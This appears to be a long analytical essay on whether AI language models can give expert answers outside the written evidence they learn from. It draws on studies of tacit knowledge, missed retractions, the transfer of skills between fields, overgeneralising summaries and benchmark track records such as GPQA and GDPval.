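Scientists publish positive findings much more readily than negative ones. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in a battery. Several groups may screen a family of these materials and abandon it without publishing the negative result. A model that had read every paper on the subject might then recommend a material that insiders gave up on years ago. Searching wouldn't help, because retrieval gives a model access only to what someone has written down.

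They also cite a 2016 experiment in which chemists trained a machine-learning model on unpublished failed attempts at synthesis and used it to choose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. The model's choices worked better than those of experienced chemists, so the failures were useful to software too, once somebody supplied them.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, in which they took research puzzles from preprints and had 26 language models suggest hypotheses. The human authors rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent (0.8% of the papers), but every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had made such a prediction, none of the models did. Bao and colleagues offer the shortage of published null results as one possible explanation, but a model could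 have information about plenty of failures and still suggest positive effects because most written hypotheses are positive.

### Craft knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is what people know but haven't put into words, or can't. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), the sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne give an example from the early days of a type of gas laser. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor joined by a lead to the upper electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so people who worked from the diagram stood it on the bench, and their lasers didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, which was essential because a long lead has too much inductance (it resists rapid changes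 in current). Laser builders understood this and wrote it down only later.

Craft knowledge of this sort is eventually written down, but new techniques keep creating more of it. Some of it may also be recoverable from what experts have already written. *The Relic Condition* (2026) uses Collins's division of tacit knowledge into relational (nobody has had a reason to write it down), somatic (it lies in bodily skill) and collective (it lies in a community's practices), and argues that scholars' publications unintentionally expose much of the relational kind. In computing, *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) treats missing details as recoverable from the code of related papers, from running the code, or from conventions that many programmers share. Laboratory notebooks can also help, although a public chatbot normally has no access to them. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns notebooks into instructions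 for AI agents, explicitly does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded.

The most direct test of current models comes from Benchling, which makes software that many biologists use to record their work. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 tasks from cases in which scientists had changed a published laboratory method during real experiments. They gave nine models the published method, a question written from the scientist's point of view and internet access, then graded the answers against the changes the scientist had made. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental results, and worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or judging which approach an expert would prefer.

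No human scientists took the test, and the testers had picked difficult tasks, so these scores don't show that the models fall short of experts. The models also couldn't ask which reagents and instruments the laboratory had, so they may have lost some marks because they lacked facts that a human adviser would have asked for.

Written advice also seems to be a limited way to teach laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, half with language models and the internet and half with the internet alone. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models tended to get further through the steps, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. *LLM Novice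 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit from models on biology tasks that novices could do entirely at a computer, where accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

That contrast fits the idea that models convey a field's written knowledge better than its manual skills. But answering questions requires knowledge of what tends to go wrong and what the signs are, not manual skill, and people can put much of that knowledge into words.

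### Papers that specialists ignore

Specialists also know which papers to ignore. Collins sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. Its author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists called it "professionally done", yet they all chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper resembled many earlier attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments by talking to one another, and that models have no access to those conversations.

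Models can often reach the same verdict from text. Collins and Thorne themselves asked 18 models in 2025 whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no. In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues had two experts mark an ordinary version of ChatGPT on five questions about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and attracts many amateur theories. The marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10, and ChatGPT endorsed none of the amateur formulas. But in both cases, critics had already written plenty for a model to learn from. Physicists who ignore a paper usually write nothing about it, so a new fringe paper may have no published criticism.

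Language models can miss even retractions, which should be easier to learn about because journals announce them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training data ended. The models denied the retraction in 82% to 88% of cases, often on the ground that the title and abstract didn't mention one. They very rarely called a sound paper retracted.

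The models' training data probably included news of many of these retractions, but it had no effect on their answers. Under the working definition of a trespassing answer, a system has evidence only if that evidence can affect its answers. A model may therefore have been trained on something without having it as evidence.

Web search does not reliably stop AI tools from mishandling retracted papers. For *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight of the papers. Three tools designed for research never got all five right, possibly because they relied on outdated databases. *AI misuse of retracted literature*, an undated comparison, used 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o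 relied on retracted work in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind a question, so here a better command of the literature made it easier to repeat a withdrawn result.

Most of these models are now out of date, and none of the studies gave human specialists the same test. Researchers also miss retractions, but specialists are likely to hear about a scandal in their own small field, and they can warn colleagues who haven't.

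### How much of the evidence search finds

Search is most useful for recent work. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of it chatbots find. They asked three chatbots 20 clinical questions from that year's reviews by Cochrane, whose teams search systematically for every relevant trial, and requested citations to the original studies. A single answer cited on average 39% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. The average was 63% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, 37% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

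An answer that cites 39% of the trials may still be right. The chatbots were more likely to cite large trials, and each doubling of a trial's size raised the odds of a citation by half. Large trials usually deserve more weight, so a handful of them may be enough for a question about adults in general. In a narrower field, such as the treatment of newborns, the only relevant trials may be small ones, which the chatbots were more likely to miss. Answers also cited a slightly smaller share of the studies when the question seemed to come from a patient (36%) than from a researcher (43%).

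### Interactional and contributory expertise

Collins and another sociologist, Robert Evans, distinguish several levels of familiarity with a field. Someone with *primary source knowledge* has read its journal articles. Someone with *interactional expertise* can discuss the field's work fluently with the people who do it. Someone with *contributory expertise* can do the work and advance the field. Contributory experts normally have interactional expertise as well.

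In *Expertise Revisited I* (2015), Collins and Evans argue that a person can acquire interactional expertise through conversation alone. They claim that such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgments. If so, interactional experts could meet Ballantyne's thresholds, which require evidence and skill in interpreting it, but not the ability to run an experiment.

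Interactional expertise is much harder to get than a good vocabulary. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project building two gravitational-wave detectors with four-kilometre arms. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise far enough, and that the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the change could introduce new noise, though he thought this was a technical problem rather than a fundamental one. When Collins wrote up the exchange, he invited readers to guess his reply before reading on. He wrote that anyone who had followed the explanation but couldn't think of a reply had less interactional expertise than they felt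 they had.

UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports a later test of Collins's own expertise. A specialist set seven questions about gravitational waves, which Collins and a gravitational physicist each answered. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

The test was small, and its rules favoured Collins. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the organizers banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious differences of style. The test still shows that someone who can't do a field's research may answer conceptual questions well enough to satisfy its specialists. But Collins had spent years among the physicists, and it doesn't show that he could have learned as much from their papers.

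This is also his main objection to language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins complained that ChatGPT produced fabrications as fluently as facts. In more recent work, he says that models depend on written accounts, while new science takes shape in conversation within small groups. He doesn't think a machine needs a human body to learn a field's language, and he argued against that view in the 1990s. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, although they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

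Collins and colleagues questioned a set of models about gravitational-wave detection. Some proposed ideas that no one who had worked with the detectors would suggest, apparently overlooking the fact that the detectors can't be turned to face a different way. The team also asked the models to write up an invented discovery, a collision between a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't detect such a heavy system, because the signal's frequency would be too low.

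This only weakly supports the idea that models lack unwritten evidence. The limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks, so the models that missed it had probably read about it many times. They were also told to write a paper, not to check whether the discovery was possible. The failure looks more like the one with retractions, in which a model doesn't use what it has read.

### What GPQA shows about access to texts

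GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant subject scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on average.

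Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If someone knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest, their expected score *s* is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and therefore *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75.

On this simple model, which ignores people who could rule out some of the options, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Half an hour of reading on the web didn't make capable people competent in the field.

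Reading may still make someone competent. The specialists themselves learned a great deal by reading, though over years and with exercises and teachers. A model's training is more like that long study than like a half-hour search. GPQA shows that being able to look something up differs from having it as evidence, but it doesn't show how much evidence a system can get from reading at length.

Models' scores are usually for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out, and later models have done much better. The specialists' 65% is for the full set, so it is not directly comparable with a model's Diamond score. Specialists would probably do better on Diamond, because its compilers kept only questions that specialists had got right.

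A high score on Diamond is good evidence that a model can use difficult written science. It is a poor guide to how well the model can handle the rest of a field's evidence, because each question contains the facts of the case and has a settled answer among the four options. A working chemist has to find out what is in the flask and may face a question nobody has settled.

### New results in mathematics

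In mathematics, AI systems have found results that specialists had not. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs, other software scores their output, and the model then tries to improve the best programs. The team applied it to cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. In 2025 a later Google DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 7 for two-by-two matrices, and applying it twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 for four-by-four ones.

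Measured by results, these are contributions to mathematics, which is what Collins and Evans's highest level requires. They came from systems built around models that had learned largely from text. They count against Collins and Thorne's view that models are at doctoral level in searching the literature but not in original thought. Collins and Thorne also suggest that a model's sudden improvements can reflect solutions becoming common in human writing, but that can't explain a result nobody had written down.

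Collins and Thorne do allow a role for machines in what they call "hypernormal" science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Both results fit that description fairly well, since people chose the problem and software could score every attempt. Neither system decided which problems were worth attempting or developed concepts for them, which a mathematician also has to do.

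The results are less informative about the chatbots that the public uses. FunSearch or AlphaEvolve may fail many times and still produce one correct result that everyone can trust, because software discards the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot a mathematical question usually gets a single unchecked answer. The results show that a model trained largely on text can help to advance a mathematical field, but not how often its ordinary answers in that field are right.

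### Fields whose evidence comes from outside texts

Reading gives more of the evidence in mathematics than in most fields, because that evidence consists mostly of definitions and proofs, and a model can read all of these. Mathematicians also have unpublished knowledge of failed approaches, but a system can rediscover these failures by trying the approaches itself. Bisht and colleagues stress that feedback is fast, since a proof checker accepts a result or points to an error within seconds. For a new battery material, a calculation takes hours and indicates only indirectly whether the material will be stable. Making the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the measurements. More reasoning can't replace the experiment, although a system that receives laboratory results can get this kind of evidence too.

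In medicine, the published literature is more likely to be sufficient for a general question than for one about a particular patient. A model that has read the published trials and can use them may have enough evidence to say whether a common drug lowers blood pressure in adults. Whether a particular patient should take the drug also depends on their other medicines, their kidney function and what a doctor finds on examining them. Access to the patient's records gives a model more of that evidence, but the records contain only what somebody measured and wrote down.

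Law is closer to mathematics in one respect, since statutes and judgments are texts. A model could learn the legal test for unfair dismissal by reading them. But lawyers also know about confidential settlements and the habits of local courts. If an employee asks whether their dismissal was unfair, the answer also depends on the facts of the case, which may include letters the model hasn't seen and testimony that witnesses haven't yet given.

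## Whether skills carry over from one field to another

Psychologists call the use of old learning in a new setting *transfer*, and Ballantyne uses their experiments to argue that trespassers should seldom count on it. Yet people who have learned to weigh evidence in one field often expect to do it just as well in another. A physicist, for example, may assume that years of careful reasoning about stars will help with arguments about the mind.

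### Experiments on human transfer

Transfer succeeded in a classic 1941 experiment that repeated a 1908 study. Boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati had to hit a small underwater target with a BB gun. Light bends when it passes from water into air, so a boy who aimed at where the target appeared to be would almost certainly miss. The researchers explained this bending, called refraction, to a randomly chosen group of the boys. When the researchers then changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

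These boys applied a principle from one task to a very similar one. Psychologists call this *near transfer*, because the old and new settings are similar in subject, place, timing and purpose. In *far transfer* the settings differ in most of these ways, as when an astrophysicist takes up the philosophy of mind. The difference is one of degree, and learning generally helps less the further people move from the setting where it took place. Many researchers are pessimistic about the evidence for far transfer.

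A 1991 study by the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg comes closer to the case of a trespassing expert. He gave professional historians and final-year high school students fragmentary, inconsistent documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution, and asked them to explain what had happened. The historians considered who had written each document, and with what intentions, before deciding how far to believe it. The students judged the documents by their own experience, which led to mistakes. Specialists in American history did best, but historians from other specialties still did better than the students, because their skill at reading sources had partly carried over.

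Other attempts at transfer failed. In Brazil, children who could do the arithmetic for selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In an experiment, people who had solved one version of a puzzle failed to solve a second version with the same structure, because one was about medicine and the other about warfare.

A skill can also carry over to a problem where it doesn't belong, which psychologists call *overzealous transfer*. Among ordinary mathematics problems, experimenters asked middle-school students the age of a ship's captain whose cargo was 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that adding is what you do in such problems. This is closer to trespassing than the Brazilian children's difficulty, because the student thought the question was easy, whereas a child who can't do a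 sum on paper usually knows that something has gone wrong.

Most people in these experiments were children or were solving brain-teasers. Only Wineburg's historians had spent decades mastering a field, and they did transfer some of their skill. The experiments give trespassers reason not to assume that their skills have carried over, but they don't show that this never happens. Ballantyne allows that experts can reasonably expect transfer if they know that two fields share a deep structure. For example, a boy who understands how water bends light can expect to cope with a new depth of water. He would have much less reason for confidence with another liquid, which might bend light by a different amount.

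### Transitive expert error

Experts may make the same mistake as the students when another field looks like their own. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) defines *transitive expert error* as reasoning that is sound in an expert's own field but fails in a similar-looking one where causes work differently. In Mars's theory, experts recognize familiar vocabulary, patterns or equations and overlook the difference in causes. They also remain confident, partly because nothing feels unfamiliar and partly because other people keep treating them as authorities. Mars expects the error to be worst when two fields use the same words for different things, people want an immediate answer, and feedback comes late.

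Ballantyne doubts that skills transfer, but his argument requires only that a physicist's skills may not help in another field. Mars goes further and predicts that they can do harm, so that an expert does worse than a novice on the same problem because the novice finds it strange and proceeds carefully.

Mars's main example is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had hired physicists and mathematicians to price complex investments, and some of their models borrowed the mathematics of heat flow. The equations fitted past prices well. But traders, unlike particles, change their behavior in response to models of it. When many firms followed similar risk models and cut their holdings at the same time, they helped cause the kind of crash the models had rated improbable. The example makes the theory easier to understand but is weak evidence for it, because the crisis had many causes and nobody compared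 the physicists with novices who faced the same decisions.

Mars then extends the theory to AI systems that route questions to specialist components. Some systems choose between several models, tools or collections of documents. A *mixture-of-experts* model does something similar internally: it contains many smaller networks, and a part called the router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Such systems could fail in two ways:

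- The router picks the wrong specialist because of a superficial resemblance. If someone asks how a fishing net handles a sudden increase in load, the words "net" and "load" might send the question to a component that specializes in computer networks.
- No suitable specialist exists, but the router has to pick one anyway, so it picks the least unsuitable.

In both cases the chosen component may produce an answer that is fluent and technical but wrong. Mars suggests consulting several components, treating disagreement between them as a warning, and training a separate component to detect questions that none of the others can handle.

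All this is theory, since Mars reports no new experiments and describes the AI examples as illustrations that still need testing. The comparison with human experts also seems loose for mixture-of-experts models. Their routers typically work token by token, and a network that engineers call an "expert" need not specialize in anything like law or biology. Even when the router has to choose some network, the whole model can still answer "I don't know". The theory fits better where a system sends an entire question to, say, a medical or a legal model. It also predicts that confident errors should be especially common where two fields share vocabulary but differ in how things work, and researchers could test this on any model.

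### Questions altered so that the familiar answer fails

Testers can look for overzealous transfer by altering a familiar problem so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. One such familiar problem is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. The first pick is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three.

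Now suppose the host doesn't know where the prize is, opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to find nothing. This is certain to happen if the first pick was right, but has only an even chance of happening if it was wrong:

- first pick right, nothing behind the opened door: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- first pick wrong, nothing behind the opened door: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

The two cases are equally likely, so switching now wins only half the time. Someone who answers "two-thirds" to both versions has probably recognized the puzzle without noticing the change. A wrong answer alone wouldn't prove this, because the altered version might be harder. A good test also includes the original problem and some unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty.

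Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took research questions that published papers had answered and altered them in a similar way. He changed one core part of each question (the task or setting, the method, the outcome or the study design), changed two, or moved the question to a distant field. He kept an altered question only if searches found no paper that answered it. Then he asked OpenAI's Astra and Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet, all with web search, whether anyone had studied it.

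The models often claimed that a paper answered the question completely or in all but one part. These claims were mostly right when Zyskind had changed one part of the question and mostly wrong when he had changed more. For Astra, the share of wrong claims was 51 percentage points higher on the more heavily altered questions. The models overstated how well loosely related papers answered the question at similar rates however much it had been altered, but fewer papers closely matched the heavily altered questions, so a larger share of the claims was wrong.

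Of the models' 138 wrong claims about the heavily altered questions, 109 overstated how closely the paper that had answered the original question matched the new one. When that paper differed from the new question in several core parts, the models still called it a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers that differed as much. The models, like the students who added up the sheep and goats, gave an answer that fitted a more familiar question.

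A model can show a skill in a direct test and fail to use it when a user asks an ordinary question. Unlike the students, the models could usually recognize the mistake when directed to it. When Zyskind separately asked them to compare each paper with the question, they rejected 120 of the 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of the 245 correct ones. In another test, on 40 questions from newly accepted papers, Astra correctly judged 98% to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made better judgments but had larger gaps between those judgments and their ordinary answers.

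Zyskind tested how models compare questions, not whether they solve altered problems by the wrong method, so his results are only indirect evidence of failed transfer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes an example closer to the Monty Hall design. Testers raised the threshold in a question about AI coding scores to 90%. GPT-5.4 found scores of about 85% and still answered yes, reasoning that rapid progress made 90% by June 2025 more likely than not. The paper counts this as an error because the model used a forecast instead of evidence that the threshold had been met. This is only one example, and a person might have made the same guess.

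### Summaries that claim more than the studies show

Part of the skill of interpreting evidence is knowing which cases a result applies to. Suppose a drug lowered blood sugar in teenagers in a 26-week trial. A doctor who reads that it "is effective and safe" might give it to patients unlike those in the trial, or for much longer.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models overgeneralize results when summarizing research. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it applied a result to a whole category without a quantity, put the result in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. Even changing "was" to "is" in "surgery was associated with less cancer" counted, because the past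 tense limits the claim to the patients in the study.

Only 20% of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows the percentage of their summaries that had one, both when the model was simply asked for a summary and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
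| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, and it raised them for every model that received both requests except Claude. No Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with digests that medical experts had written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' digests.

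The study measured departures from the original text, not false statements. Other research that the model has learned about may justify a broader claim. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 often cited established knowledge or related findings to justify its reading of a broad scientific claim. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial wants to know what that trial found, and can't tell which parts of the answer came from elsewhere.

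Most of these models are now old, but newer ones have a related problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. The team considers a conclusion that scores 3 or more materially misleading.

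On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more for overclaiming was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Singha Roy and colleagues think systems overclaim partly because they read too little of their sources. This can't be the whole explanation, because Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and was still one of the two systems that overclaimed least.

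Models also strengthen claims when they only have to reword them. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, most of them small, paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave a lung disease as a possible explanation for what an X-ray showed, and a model's paraphrase dropped the "possible". The models changed the level of certainty in 38% to 64% of their paraphrases of scientific findings, and most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for medical sentences. One Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A language model judged these changes too. People who judged a sample of the same sentences and paraphrases often disagreed with one another, but the model's judgments matched their average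 better than a typical person's did.

These results may reflect writing habits carried into a field they don't suit. The present tense and a clear conclusion suit most explanatory writing, and a model trained on all kinds of text may also use them in medicine, where "was" and "may" convey how strong the evidence is. Belem and colleagues found some support for this. When they asked for a newspaper version of a finding, two of the models adopted phrases typical of science journalism, and the level of certainty changed in about 75% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a different cause, that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

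Human writers exaggerate too. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that media reports exaggerated around 30% of the scientific findings they covered. A model that overclaims may therefore be no worse than a newspaper, but its users may rely on it instead of a specialist.

### The track-record reply

Ballantyne doubts that skills carry over, largely because trespassers have no track record in the new field. He compares them to a classically trained pianist who claims to play jazz in the style of Oscar Peterson without ever having studied it. The sensible way to test that claim is to ask him to play. Pauling could hardly have treated thousands of cancer patients to show that his judgment in chemistry extended to medicine, but testers can give a model thousands of questions in any field.

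A track record in a field is a good defence of a generalist model. Whether skills carry over matters to trespassers because, without a track record in the new field, they have to guess whether their skills will work there. If a model has answered a large and fair sample of a field's questions well, its users don't need to guess, and it makes no difference which field the model learned the skill in.

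*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of AI models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal documents, nursing reports and sales forecasts. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

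The graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Its strengths included layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly. Those models are now more than a year old, and OpenAI's scores had been rising roughly linearly with each new model, so current models probably do considerably better.

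This kind of win rate leaves out much of what a user would need to know. It compares whole pieces of work, so a model can win on presentation despite a factual weakness. Even the professionals agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That would be under 2% of all GPT-5's work on the test, but an occasional dangerous answer matters more in nursing than in retail.

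The tasks are also clearer than much real work. The instructions supply the context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, private information or talking to other people. When they shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. A chatbot's users often leave out this context without realizing it matters.

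Another difficulty is the number of tasks. The full test has 30 for each occupation, and the public part has five. Suppose testers pick *n* tasks at random from a field in which a model fails at a rate *p*. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set this chance at 5%, we get the highest failure rate that a perfect score still leaves reasonably possible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

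A model that passes all five of its test tasks could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 30 tasks, the limit is about 10%. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, a model would need to pass about 300 tasks without failing any. An occupation is also far broader than most of Ballantyne's fields, so a set of 30 tasks, like a medical examination, may include very little from a particular field.

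More tests will fill some of the gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 further tasks that add 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks are more demanding than the public GDPval tasks, typically taking an expert four hours instead of 2.3 and requiring six files instead of one. But 83 tasks across so many occupations can show little about any one of them.

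A test of one skill can give a very different impression from a broad average. Drawing conclusions from a body of research matters in many medical fields, and in September 2026 *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested this skill by comparing seven recent models' conclusions with those of 185 Cochrane reviews. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both including the right facts and leaving out wrong ones. The best score when the test first came out was 0.337. The models are improving, but a user who knew only that they rivalled professionals at office work would probably have expected a higher score.

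A model's track record also depends on how its answers are graded. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), standard measures showed only a small gap between experts' summaries of research and those of models from early 2025. The specialists' written comments pointed to a larger gap, because the models' summaries often lacked clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.

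### From tested fields to their neighbours

Nobody can test a model in every narrow field, so users will often have to rely on its record in a neighbouring one. How far this is justified depends on how a dispute about human experts is resolved. One objection to Ballantyne is that experts are justified in crossing into neighbouring fields more often than he allows, because their fields overlap and some lie entirely inside others.

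On one view, experts may speak about another field as far as their own competence extends into it. Suppose an oncologist recommends a bone marrow transplant, but the haematologist in charge of the patient's care knows that the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to qualify for one. The haematologist may be right to reject the advice despite not being an expert in oncology. Similarly, an estate agent who has seen many house purchases may know enough about mortgages to spot a mistake in a lender's documents. A hospital lawyer who helps draft the policy on brain death can explain the criteria for it, but shouldn't advise on ventilator settings.

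Ballantyne's definitions can accommodate these cases. His fields can be very narrow, so a haematologist with the evidence and skills to answer this question isn't trespassing. The disagreement is mainly about whether to distrust experts who cross into a nearby field until they show competence there, or to expect some competence from the start. Wineburg's study supports expecting some competence, since historians from other specialties did better than the students. But they did worse than the specialists in American history, so some competence in a nearby field is no reason to assume full expertise there.

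The generous view is harder to apply to a model. People know that haematologists understand some oncology because the two specialties share much of their training. A model has no such curriculum, so nobody can tell in advance which fields its skills will carry over between. If Mars is right, fields that share vocabulary may also be where a model's mistakes are hardest to notice. In Zyskind's tests, too, the models most often overstated papers that were related to the question.

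Testers could measure how well a model's record in one field predicts its performance in a neighbouring field by testing models on both. If models that do well on questions about drug doses for adults nearly always do well on doses for children, a good record on adult doses is some evidence of skill with children's doses. If models often do well on one and badly on the other, a model needs a separate record for children's doses.

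## Questions that need several fields at once

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is especially common on hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Nobody can become an expert on all of them, so people usually need help from colleagues in other fields. He compares such a group to people starting a jigsaw puzzle with different vocabularies, aims and ideas of what the problem is.

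A generalist model seems better placed than any one expert to answer a question that spans several fields, because its developers trained it on writing from every field involved and it can draw on all of them in a single answer. But a good answer also requires recognizing which fields are relevant, allowing for their different standards of evidence, and combining their results correctly.

### Should schools close during an influenza pandemic?

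This question has parts that belong to at least five fields.

| Field | Its part of the question | What an answer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology | How far would closing schools slow the virus? | Records of past outbreaks, simulations |
| Education research | How much would pupils lose, and which pupils would lose most? | Test results, attendance records, surveys |
| Economics | What would closure cost, and how much would it save? | Wages, treatment costs, values placed on lives |
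| Law | Who may order a closure, and for how long? | Statutes and court rulings |
| Ethics | Who can fairly be asked to bear the harm? | Arguments about principles and cases |

The epidemiology alone is difficult. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a systematic review, found no randomized trials of school closure. It gave observational studies more weight than simulations, whose assumptions are harder to check, but observational studies can mislead too. In 2008 Hong Kong closed its kindergartens and primary schools for two weeks after three children had died, apparently from influenza. *Effects of School Closures, 2008 Winter Influenza Season, Hong Kong* (Cowling, Lau and colleagues, 2008) found no substantial effect on community transmission, but *School Closure to Reduce Influenza Transmission* (Koonin, Cetron and colleagues, 2009) pointed out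 that the epidemic had peaked in late February, before the schools closed on March 12. *Substantial Impact of School Closure on the Transmission Dynamics* (Kawano and Kakehashi, 2015) reported a large effect in the Japanese city of Oita during the 2009 pandemic.

Fields have different standards of evidence. A statute can be enough to settle who may close a school, and no experiment could show whether closing one is fair. If a model ranked all evidence the way a medical reviewer would, it might give too little weight to the legal and ethical parts of a question.

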